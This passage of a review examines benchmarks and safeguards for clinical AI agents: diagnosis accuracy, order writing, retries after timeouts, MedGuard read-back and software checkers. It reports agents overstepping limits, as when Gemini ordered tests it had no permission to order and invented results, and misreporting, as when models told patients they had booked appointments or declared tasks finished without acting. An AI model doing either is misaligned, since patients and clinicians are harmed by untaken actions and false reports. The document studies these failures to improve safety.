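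A modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit or discharge 80 patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lungs. The researchers based the correct answers on two standard severity scores, which they did not give to MIRA. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, as well as 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 clot patients who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs a bed, but it would strain a full hospital.

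A board-certified doctor checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys and no conflicts with a known allergy. That sounds reassuring, but 56 is a small number. If a severe interaction occurs in a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none in 56 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁶. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one where this chance falls to 5%:

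(1 − *p*)⁵⁶ = 0.05, so 56 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/56, or about 5%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* cases without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A hospital that treated 10,000 such patients a year could see around 500 severe interactions without contradicting the study. By the same rule, MIRA could still miss about 8% of necessary admissions, even though it caught all 38.

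The doctor could also rate a case "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted the prescription, so a drug could get this rating even if the patient had an unrecorded allergy to it.

The 56 patients had 468 prescriptions, including drugs they already took at home. The numeric dose was right in 97.6% of prescriptions and the route (by mouth or into a vein, for instance) in about 97%, which leaves 11 wrong doses and 15 wrong routes.

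Ferber and colleagues also changed one patient characteristic at a time, such as language or anxiety, and tested each change on 80 cases. Changing the patient's sex lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). They describe MIRA's performance as stable because this drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for six comparisons. A fairer reading is that 80 cases are too few to tell whether the drop is real, and a possible drop of this size deserves a larger test.

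### Specialist questions from real practice

PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, turns 100 electronic consultations at Stanford into tasks across 21 specialties. In each consultation, a family doctor sent a specialist a question, and the specialist read the chart and wrote back with advice. Eleven clinicians checked the tasks. The agent gets the patient's record and a set of instructions, and has up to 100 steps to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place any orders and write up the plan.

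The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, several per task. Code checks whether the right orders exist in the record. An LLM judge grades most of the reasoning and the written plan against a rubric. For values such as a risk score, a model extracts the agent's figure and code compares it with the correct value. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it and reports tiredness, a racing heart and unstable blood pressure. In the primary form of the disease, the adrenal glands themselves fail and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone normally. This patient has the secondary form,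 caused by long use of steroid eye drops and opioids, but her diagnosis is listed only as "unspecified".

Claude Opus 4.6 found the relevant diagnoses, drugs and test results. It then diagnosed the primary form because her level of renin, an enzyme that rises in that form, was high. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. Her chart showed that her aldosterone was not low, so she didn't need the drug, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. The agent passed two of the six checkpoints, and its final write-up repeated the wrong diagnosis.

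#### Where the agents failed

The table shows how the failed checkpoints divide by type.

| Type of checkpoint | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Placing orders | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Finding data | 12.4% | 10.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. The table alone doesn't establish this, because each type's share of the failures depends on how many checkpoints test it. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If the other tasks are similar, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if agents were equally likely to fail every type of checkpoint.

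In a closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, plainly wrong conclusions, like the one in the adrenal case, were rare. Usually the agent was on the right track but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The typical failure with orders was to describe an action in the note without placing the order.

GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.6 mainly because it was more thorough. Opus sometimes contradicted the chart, for instance by saying that a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug that was on the medication list. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 stayed closer to the data because it made more tool calls, 42 per task compared with 25 for Opus. But making more calls is not enough, since Kimi-K2.6 also made 42 per task and completed only 17% of the tasks.

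### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Liu and colleagues ran every model three times on every task, which makes it possible to separate ability from reliability. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are failures. For pass^k, the tau-bench measure that requires all *k* attempts to succeed, Liu and colleagues use (*c*/*n*)ᵏ. The two measures are equal when *k* is 1 and move apart as *k* grows. Extra attempts can only raise pass@k and can only lower pass^k.

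| Model (May 2026) | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 9.7% | 1% |

GPT-5.5's successes cluster on certain tasks, as GPT-4o's did on tau-bench. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be only about 10% (0.463³).

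The published scores can be used to reconstruct the full split. Liu and colleagues' leaderboard defines pass^3 as the share of tasks where all three runs succeed, so GPT-5.5 had 28 such tasks. The pass@3 figure cannot be a simple count, because 57.4% of 100 tasks is not a whole number. It matches the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)³, where *c* is the number of successful runs out of *n*, if the split is the one in the last column below. The same formula reproduces the scores of the next three models.

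| Successful runs out of three | Tasks expected at a uniform 46.3% | Tasks for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 0 | 15 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 therefore completed 62 tasks at least once, more than its pass@3 suggests. The outcome varied between runs on 34 of them, so a clinician could get a good plan from one run and a bad plan for the same patient from the next. Rerunning the 38 tasks it never completed would probably not help.

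Limiting the agent to the kinds of task it completed three times out of three would not ensure reliability, because three runs are too few. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will still succeed three times in a row about half the time.

### Why one agent beats doctors and another fails half its tasks

A better model cannot explain MIRA's higher scores, because GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.5. The tests themselves are very different.

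MIRA was tested on eight common diseases, most of which have a recognisable pattern and a standard treatment. PhysicianBench takes its questions from family doctors who wanted a specialist's help, so the easy cases had mostly been filtered out already. The selection of MIRA's cases instead filtered out harder ones. Ferber and colleagues required a matching emergency diagnosis and excluded patients whose records lacked essential information, such as a chest image for pneumonia. The exclusion was reasonable because nobody could have diagnosed those patients from the data, but agents in real hospitals will regularly encounter such charts.

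The patient's history was also easier to use than in PhysicianBench, where the agent has to find it in years of entries. A doctor had written the history in a discharge summary after the diagnosis was known, and had presumably kept what turned out to matter. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis too early in 933 conversations, but its account could still be more orderly than that of a frightened person in pain.

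Scoring probably makes the biggest difference. Ferber and colleagues report a separate average for each skill, while PhysicianBench gives no credit for a task unless every part is right. With 670 checkpoints in 100 tasks, the average task has 6.7. If an agent passes each one independently with probability *q*, it completes *q*⁶·⁷ of the tasks, and

0.89⁶·⁷ ≈ 0.46

If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would score about the same as GPT-5.5. That rate happens to equal MIRA's diagnostic accuracy. But one error can cause failures at several checkpoints, as a wrong conclusion did in the adrenal case, so GPT-5.5's true success rate per checkpoint may be somewhat below 89%.

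The same arithmetic makes MIRA look less impressive. Its 56 patients had 468 prescriptions, about eight each, and 15 of those prescriptions had the wrong route. If these errors fell at random, about 13 patients would have at least one. MIRA's score of about 97% per prescription would then be 76% per patient, before counting any wrong doses.

*KlinikeBench* (September 2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks with simulated patients, and reports both diagnostic accuracy and a stricter score on the same cases. The highest diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%. The stricter score also requires the model to take every necessary action and ask every question that a clinician marked as essential, and no model scored above 29.4% on it.

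The most useful number for a hospital would be the share of plans that contain an error a clinician would have to correct before acting, but neither study reports it. An average score can be high despite an error that hurts a patient. An all-or-nothing score gives a missing follow-up date the same weight as a dangerous drug. It also can't show whether the agent investigated properly, since *CliniCARE-Bench* found correct verdicts that rested on prohibited shortcuts.

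### Newer models and the step from diagnosis to treatment

Stronger models have come out since May, but detailed results for them are scarce. In June, the PhysicianBench leaderboard still listed only the original 12 models. *InclusionMed* (2026), published in November, reran the benchmark with one attempt per task as part of an index that scores 22 models on five medical tests. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 49.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 48.9. GPT-6 Astra scored 45.1. These scores are averages over all five tests, one of which covers hospital administration, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 46.3%.

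Stronger models still tend to do worse at treatment than at diagnosis. Liu and colleagues found this gap in most of the stronger models they tested. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed 44% of the diagnosis tasks in their study and 21% of the treatment planning tasks. *InclusionMed* later found that the ten highest-ranked models typically scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis, both on PhysicianBench and on a test of written answers to clinicians.

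*Asclepius* (2026) reports that during a simulated emergency shift, even after a correct diagnosis, agents frequently ordered no treatment for the disease, only some of the drugs in a combination, or a familiar drug instead of the one that guidelines specify. A treatment plan has several parts, so it is easier to leave incomplete than a diagnosis.

The software around the model also affects the results. PhysicianBench uses a very simple agent loop to compare models on equal terms. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, October 2026) added software to eight agents to track evidence, help them recover from errors and check their actions, then tested them on PhysicianBench and two other benchmarks. Pass@3 rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The plain PhysicianBench scores may therefore understate what a well-built product could do. However, pass@3 counts a task as solved if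 any of three attempts succeeds, and a patient normally gets only one plan.

### Dividing the work among several agents

*Asclepius* tries to close the treatment gap by dividing the work among three agents: one prioritizes patients, one diagnoses them and one completes the treatment. This resembles a hospital team, and the reasoning is sensible because each agent has less to read and a narrower job. But each handoff risks losing information.

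#### A little more accuracy for a lot more computing

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, a general agent system, against Llama 4, the model it runs on. In simulated conversations with patients, Llama 4 alone reached the right diagnosis in 51.4% of cases. Unmodified OpenManus did slightly worse, at 48.1%. With medical instructions and prompting to use its tools, it reached 60.3%, but the improvement over Llama 4 was not statistically significant. It used about 169,000 tokens per case, compared with 15,000 for the model alone, and took twice as long.

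On hard multiple-choice questions, OpenManus scored 30.3%, while its underlying model alone scored 23.2%. The gain was statistically significant, but it took about 100 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8%, not significantly worse than OpenManus, with fewer than 300 tokens per question. For these questions, a hospital would have done better to buy a stronger model than to build an agent system around a weaker one.

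These models are old, and the token counts matter less each year as computing gets cheaper. The study also can't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because OpenManus also added tools and extra reasoning steps.

#### Larger gains on a narrow decision

The most favourable results come from stroke care. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, doctors must quickly choose between dissolving it with a drug, removing it through a catheter and giving standard medical treatment. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this decision among three agents. The first summarises the case, the second follows four diagnostic steps that specialists derived from guidelines, and the third picks one of four fixed answers.

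Every reported model did better with this structure. Over the pooled cases, the accuracy of treatment recommendations rose from 72.4% to 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 57.0% to 69.5% for the much smaller Baichuan-M1-14B. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with an important omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, and the share with an invented fact fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, which is still far too high for an emergency.

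It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having several agents. The models working alone had to answer in free text, while the framework gave them four options, and multiple-choice questions are easier. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, also wrote the summaries for the weaker ones. One well-instructed agent with the same summary and four options might have done as well.

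Doctors made the right treatment decision 88.6% of the time with the framework's advice and 73.1% of the time without it. Less experienced doctors and those from other specialties improved most. However, the paper describes 161 patients, each assessed once by a single doctor, and a confidence interval as narrow as the published one would require roughly 2,000 decisions. That is close to the number 12 doctors would make if each assessed all 161 patients, so either the description or the statistics must be wrong.

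#### Good parts that make a worse whole

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of choosing the best model for each job and combining them. The study used 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases, all of which also appear in the MIRA study. The three parts of diagnosis were ordering tests, interpreting laboratory values and naming the disease. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the best model for each part and the other half to test the combinations.

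| System | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best of 26 multi-agent systems | 77.4% |
| Best single agent | 75.6% |
| Best model for each part | 67.7% |

The logs show that the combination went wrong when GPT-4o, which gathered the information, stopped before it had what the diagnosis required, such as a scan for pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the diagnosis, then tried to order the missing tests itself, which it had no permission to do, and made up the results. This happened in 165 of 1,190 cases. In the best multi-agent system, where Gemini gathered the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, invented results appeared in only five cases.

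Bedi and colleagues blame poor compatibility between models from different companies. This may be part of it, but how they chose the model for each role looks at least as important. They picked the information gatherer by how many recommended kinds of test it covered per test ordered, which favors models that stop early. Across all the systems, this measure had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses. The design made matters worse because the diagnosing agent could not send the case back, whereas a single agent that notices a missing scan can order it.

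The best team's lead over the best single agent is also weak evidence that teams diagnose better. The lead is less than two points, and the best team came from a pool of 26, while there were only eight single agents. Across all pairings of a team with a single agent, the team made more correct diagnoses in only 53%.

So far, the evidence is stronger for clear steps and a limited set of answers than for extra agents. To settle the question, a study would need to give a single agent and a team the same model, instructions, answer format and computing budget. None of these three studies did all of that. Until one does, a hospital has good reason to start with a single agent and to test any team as a whole on complete cases.

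### Practising on simulated patients

Another way to improve an agent is to let it practise whole visits. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on 57,000 invented cases, with another language model playing the patient. Each visit could include up to 60 messages and eight tool calls. The training method was GRPO, as in the study that taught a small model to search FHIR records.

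Some of the simulated patients are deliberately difficult. One is a 33-year-old woman whose lips have swollen overnight. She is polite but says very little. If the agent asks about medication, she mentions "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if asked which one. Certain blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling, so an agent that fails to follow up could treat her for an ordinary allergy and leave her on the drug.

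After each visit, an automatic grader scores the agent's diagnosis, management plan, screening questions, communication, documentation and conversational style, and deducts points for safety failures. Because the reward covers the whole visit, the agent can learn when to stop asking questions and decide, which is hard to teach by correcting individual replies.

After training, the agent's share of good diagnoses on new cases with difficult patients rose from 81% to 88%, and its rate of missed warning signs fell by 31%. Its score for management plans rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. Clinicians who did not know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 comparisons. The agent also improved on cancer cases, which were not in its training.

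The clinicians' preference matters most here because an agent that trains against a simulated patient and an automatic grader can learn to do well with both without becoming a better doctor. Human reviewers partly check for this, but they compared the trained agent with the untrained one, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with a physician. The researchers call for tests with real patients.

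The training also covers only part of a clinical agent's work. It should help most with getting a history from a patient who doesn't volunteer it, a problem that didn't arise in MIRA because its simulated patient was cooperative. During training, the agent could write documentation, but it never had to search years of chart entries or place an order.

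## Placing orders and recovering from failed steps

A treatment plan takes effect only when someone turns it into orders. The clinician may decide not to give potassium to the patient on Dyazide, so suppose another patient has the same potassium result, 3.1, but takes no drug that interacts with potassium. Under the hospital's rule, this patient should get 40 mEq by mouth. The agent has to write the order so that the pharmacist and the nurse can interpret it in only one way.

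### What goes into an order

The agent writes the order as a MedicationRequest, which has a separate field for each part of the instruction.

| Part | Potassium example | A mistake that could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The server's identifier, 4821 | The identifier of someone with the same name |
| Drug code | NDC 40032-917-01, an oral potassium product | The code for an intravenous product |
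| Dose and unit | 40 mEq | 40 mg, which is about 1/75 as much potassium chloride |
| Route | By mouth | Into a vein, where a fast dose can stop the heart |
| Frequency | Once | Daily, so that it continues after the level is normal |
| Reason | Potassium 3.1 at 5:40 a.m. | An older result |
| Status | Draft | Active, which makes it a live order |
| Signature | The responsible clinician's | The agent's own account |

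The doctor may also want a repeat potassium test at 8 the next morning. The agent orders it by creating a ServiceRequest, the FHIR resource for tests and referrals, which needs a test code and a time but no dose.

Suppose the agent drafts the potassium order at 7 a.m. and the clinician opens it at 11. In between, the laboratory posts a new potassium of 3.6, so the patient no longer needs the dose. A check at the time of drafting cannot catch this. The draft should link to the result it is based on, and ordinary software can check for a newer result, or another active potassium order, just before the signature takes effect. If it finds either, the draft goes back for review.

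The signature changes the status from "draft" to "active" and records who took responsibility. The permission to create MedicationRequests, described earlier, covers both drafts and live orders, so the hospital also needs a rule that rejects any request from the agent with a status other than "draft".

Finally, the agent fetches the order using the identifier the server returned and compares the patient, drug, dose, route and status with what the clinician signed. This confirms that the order exists, but not that a nurse has given the potassium.

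### How well agents write orders

The best-known test of these agents is MedAgentBench, from Jiang and colleagues, which has 300 tasks of ten types over the records of 100 patients. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed the most tasks, about 70%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). It completed 85% of the retrieval tasks but only 54% of the action tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at action tasks, completing 71% of them and 53% of the retrieval tasks.

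The action score is less informative than it looks, because many of the "action" tasks call for no action. Zhan and colleagues counted only 67 tasks out of 300 that require the agent to write anything. Recording a measurement and placing a referral, two of the five action types, always require it and account for 60 of the 67. The other three types, which include the potassium task, depend on a laboratory result, and only about seven of their 90 tasks require an order. An agent that never ordered potassium would make the right ordering decision for nearly every patient.

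Scores have since risen a great deal:

| System | Year | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, original tools | 2025 | 69.7% | Stanford HAI |
| GPT-4.1, redesigned tools | 2026 | 91.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, redesigned tools and memory | 2026 | 98.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 89.4% | *Cura 1T* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 91.3% | *Cura 1T* |
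| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 93.7% | *Cura 1T* |
| Cura 1T, a medical model | 2026 | 94.0% | *Cura 1T* |

Much of the gain came from better tools. *MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) replaced hand-written web requests with a dedicated tool for each kind of search or order, and added a calculator. With these, GPT-4.1 did about as well as much newer models, although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that its base model, Kimi-K2.6, often chose the right action but wrote an order that the server rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong. Training on examples of such errors helped, but the developers also used the benchmark's scores to decide which training rounds to keep, which inflates their model's score.

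The 98% figure also calls for caution, because after a failed task the agent wrote itself a note based on the expected answer, and the test then used other tasks of the same ten types. In one note, the agent wrote that it should treat a missing diabetes test as overdue. This is the benchmark's convention, and a hospital might want the opposite. On 300 new tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 88.7%, below the 95% that Chen and colleagues think patient safety requires.

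The examples of errors are more useful than the totals. The agent was asked to replace low potassium and "pair this order" with a morning test, but it sometimes ordered the test for patients whose potassium was normal. When asked to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, it cancelled one order for ondansetron, a nausea drug, but missed another that named the drug only in free text. It also failed to stop a duplicate order for heparin, a blood thinner. The benchmark's expected solution was to create a new entry for the same drug with the status "cancelled". On an ordinary FHIR server, that would leave the old order active, because creating an entry does not change an existing one. The agent had no tool for updating an order, so even a perfect score on this task would not show that it could stop a drug.

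#### Orders that nobody saves

MedAgentBench differs more from a real hospital. When an agent submits an order, the benchmark checks only that the text is in a readable format, replies that the order succeeded and saves nothing. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way because restarting the record server takes about 90 seconds. The benchmark therefore tests only the orders an agent proposes. This puts careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that searched for its order afterwards would find nothing.

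In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same referral to two addresses on the real server. The server created the referral when it was sent to the address for referrals, but rejected it at the general address. The benchmark reports success for both, so an agent that uses the wrong address gets no signal that would let it recover.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. Llama 3.1 8B, at a setting that allows some randomness, placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a code, a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score did not show the variation. These rates apply to a small, compressed model. The study also found no task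 in which an agent's orders varied but every run passed. Its results therefore show inconsistent failures in weak agents, which stronger agents may not share.

### Actions that never happen

In those 26 tasks, Llama placed no order in 72 runs, and in 61 of those runs it declared itself finished. An agent can fail to act without any error message, and a clinician who reads only its final reply may not notice.

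In the typical ordering failure on PhysicianBench, an action appears in the note but not in the orders. This can happen because Liu and colleagues give the agent one tool for writing files and others for creating orders, with no link between them. The agent can write "start potassium, repeat level tomorrow" in the note and leave the order list empty. Software could compare the note with the agent's successful tool calls and flag any action that has no matching order.

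Agents can make the same mistake when talking to patients. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 invented patients each, with 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, telehealth and personal details. The tools change the simulated clinic, so a booked slot disappears from later searches. Qwen3-Next-80B frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had called no tool. The strongest models never did this, but model strength doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-120B, another of the weaker models, rarely did it and usually offered a workaround.

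The stronger models failed more subtly, by not checking what a tool returned. If the patient's preferred time was taken, the scheduling tool could return the nearest free slot, and some agents confirmed it without comparing it with the request. Weaker agents also acted before the patient agreed, prompting replies such as "Wait, did you actually send that?" The best-performing agents asked for consent, acted, and then checked the result.

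Pass rates for carrying out these tasks correctly ranged from 58% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did the scoring and also ranked as the top two models overall. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared the two models' scores with clinicians' scores on 75 conversations and found that they agreed to within one point in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the measure. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, so the large gap between weak and strong models is more trustworthy than the order at the top.

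An agent may also notice a fact that should prompt an order but not act on it. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WARD, from 40 real patients' histories, covering 95 hospital stays. At each of 240 decision points, the model sees only what doctors could have known by then. It has to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's condition and choose the next actions. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

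| Model | Relevant evidence | Patient's condition | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 63% | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| Median of 12 models | 48% | 18% | 12% |

Kimi K3 was the best at finding evidence but only average at choosing actions. Even when models had identified a piece of evidence, they failed to make the linked response 74% to 91% of the time.

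The low scores partly reflect strict scoring. Three physicians answered 50 of the decision points under the same rules and beat the models' average by 19 points on next actions. If those 50 were typical, the physicians scored only about 31%. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about what to do next, and scoring against a fixed list of correct actions penalises reasonable choices that aren't on it. The gap between physicians and models is therefore better evidence than either score, and it was widest for next actions.

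Ding and colleagues also let four models manage ten of the cases from start to finish, with up to 40 actions per case. Only 11.5% of the actions moved the patient's care forward. A case had about 14 such steps on average, so an agent that used all 40 actions at that rate would complete fewer than five. A perfect agent would reach a rate of at least 35%, but not 100%, because some actions only gather information.

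### When the server does not answer

Suppose the agent sends the potassium order and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the server may have saved the order but its confirmation was lost. The agent sees the same timeout either way. If the server saved the order, trying again puts a second one in the chart, and the patient may get 80 mEq instead of 40. If it didn't, giving up leaves the patient untreated.

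A task with several orders can also fail halfway. The server might save the potassium order but reject the follow-up test. Repeating the whole task would then order potassium twice. FHIR lets software send both orders as one transaction, which the server must either complete or reject as a whole.

The cleanest protection against duplicate orders is a unique request identifier, which online payment systems also use. The orchestrator creates the identifier before the first attempt and attaches it to every retry. If the server already holds an order with that identifier, it returns that order instead of creating another. FHIR has a version of this called conditional create, but not every server supports it. The identifier should come from the orchestrator because a model might generate a new one for each attempt, and the server then couldn't recognize the retry as a duplicate.

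Without such support, the agent has to search the record after a write whose outcome is uncertain, to check whether the order is there. Zhan and colleagues built this check into MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Before the agent creates an order, MedGuard lists any equivalent orders already in the chart. After a timeout, it searches again. If exactly one new order has appeared, it treats the write as successful. If none has, it retries once. If several have, it reports the outcome as uncertain.

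#### What read-back achieved

The MedToolFault benchmark tests this using the MedAgentBench tasks, but its server actually saves the orders, and it introduces six types of fault: timeouts during writes, changed search parameters, temporary server errors, outdated results, another patient's data and conflicting sources. A run is a "safe success" only if the answer is right, the required change is in the record and nothing forbidden has changed.

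Without protection, the agents failed in 32% to 68% of runs with a fault, even on tasks they could otherwise complete. Faults lowered the safe success rate of Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on from 88% to 45%, and MedGuard raised it to 89%. In the 60 timeouts where the server had already saved the order, a simple rule of retrying after an error made Qwen3-8B create 51 duplicates. It created five when the model chose how to respond, and none with MedGuard. None of the nine configurations that Zhan and colleagues tested created duplicates in these cases with MedGuard.

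Telling an agent to be careful worked much less well than using MedGuard. With a checklist for verifying identities and uncertain writes, GPT-OSS-20B achieved 69% safe success under faults, about the same as without it (70%), while MedGuard raised safe success to 92%. In a test that capped tool calls at 12, MedGuard's extra checks increased Qwen3.5-9B's calls per task only from 2.7 to 3.3, and the model used about half as many tokens.

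But MedGuard did not make every agent safer. The table shows safe success across all faults, and how often an agent made a forbidden change in the 202 runs where the task required an action.

| Model | Safe success, without | Safe success, with MedGuard | Forbidden changes, without | Forbidden changes, with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 76% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48% | 76% | 73 | 48 |
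| Gemma-3-12B | 38% | 46% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 14% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7% | 14% | 22 | 71 |

Llama and Phi could complete few of the tasks even without faults. Their results likely arose because MedGuard helped them get far enough to write something, and what they wrote was often wrong. A hospital should therefore check that an agent chooses the right orders before adding software that helps the orders go through. All the models in the study are small, and larger ones may recover better without help.

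Supporting software can also make agents complete fewer tasks. On a set of rule-based tasks, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to zero, but the agent's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the order. Tang and Wang's supporting software improved how agents checked their actions in 23 of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, but GPT-5.4's pass@3 on a test of hospital administration fell from 27% to 11%.

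Read-back also depends on a saved order showing up at once and on nobody else writing to the chart. When Zhan and colleagues briefly hid the saved order from MedGuard's search, all four models they tried failed all 60 times, because MedGuard's rule is to send another order when it finds no new one. When another user added an equivalent order at the same moment, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 60 of 120 runs. Both situations are common on a busy ward. A unique identifier that the server checks should handle them better, because it ties each order to one request, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

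### Limiting what an agent can order

Read-back confirms that the record contains what the agent meant to order. It doesn't catch cases where the agent meant to order the wrong thing, so the hospital also needs limits that apply whatever the agent decides. The table ranks these limits from strongest to weakest based on what each limit makes impossible, because none of these studies compares them directly.

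| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any order by the agent | A clinician acts on bad advice |
| Draft orders | Any order without a signature | A clinician signs a bad draft |
| Narrow order sets | Any drug or test outside a short list | The agent picks the wrong item on the list |
| Dose limits in software | Doses above a ceiling | A wrong dose below the ceiling |
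| Reversible actions | Permanent effects, if someone notices in time | The patient gets the drug first |

Although their agent scored above 90%, Chen and colleagues want it only to recommend starting or stopping a medication, with a physician making the final decision. Stopping a drug deserves the same caution as starting one, since a patient can have a stroke if an agent stops their blood thinner and no one notices.

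A narrow order set suits the potassium task well. The hospital could limit the agent to one oral product, a few fixed doses and one follow-up test. This would make an intravenous order impossible and remove most of the coding errors that made servers reject orders. The agent couldn't handle unusual patients with so few options, but a doctor should see those patients anyway.

Software outside the model has to enforce dose limits. The hospital's rule sets no maximum dose. At a potassium of 2.5, which is dangerously low, it gives 100 mEq by mouth, even though the patient urgently needs a doctor. A limit of 40 mEq per order would stop that. It would not stop a 40 mEq order repeated after a timeout, because each order is within the limit, so the software should add up everything ordered for the patient over the day. A maximum dose also can't catch a dose that is too low, or a normal dose that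 is unsafe because the patient's kidneys are failing.

Being able to cancel an order is the weakest protection because it depends on timing. Anyone can cancel an unsigned draft without consequences, and a pharmacist can still stop a signed order before the drug leaves the pharmacy. Cancelling the order after the patient has taken the drug only corrects the chart.

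## Checking an agent's work with software

A dose limit of 40 mEq does not stop an agent from ordering 40 mEq for a patient whose potassium level it never looked up. Catching that mistake requires checking how the agent arrived at the order. Clinicians in a busy hospital cannot read the log of every run, so developers use other software to do much of this checking.

### Three kinds of checker

The simplest software check compares the agent's result with a reference answer prepared in advance, as most benchmarks do. Ordinary code can compare doses, but free-text answers often require a language model to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. Ferber and colleagues used one to grade MIRA's diagnoses, and its verdicts matched a physician's in 96.5% of 200 cases. This task is fairly easy for a model because it is given the correct diagnosis.

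Software can check an agent's work against fixed rules without a reference answer. For the potassium order, a program can check that the order names the right patient, that the agent fetched a potassium result first and that the dose follows from the result. MedGuard, the program that searches for duplicate orders after a timeout, also uses rules. Rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. According to Zhan and colleagues, MedGuard does not infer time limits that the agent's request left out, so a potassium value from three weeks ago could pass as the latest one.

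An LLM judge is a language model that reads some or all of the agent's log and decides whether the agent did the task correctly and safely. It can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also miss errors or flag good work as wrong.

Only rules and LLM judges can check an agent's work live, before an order takes effect, because nobody has written a reference answer for a new patient. Reference answers are still useful for testing how well rules and LLM judges work.

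### Planting errors to test the judges

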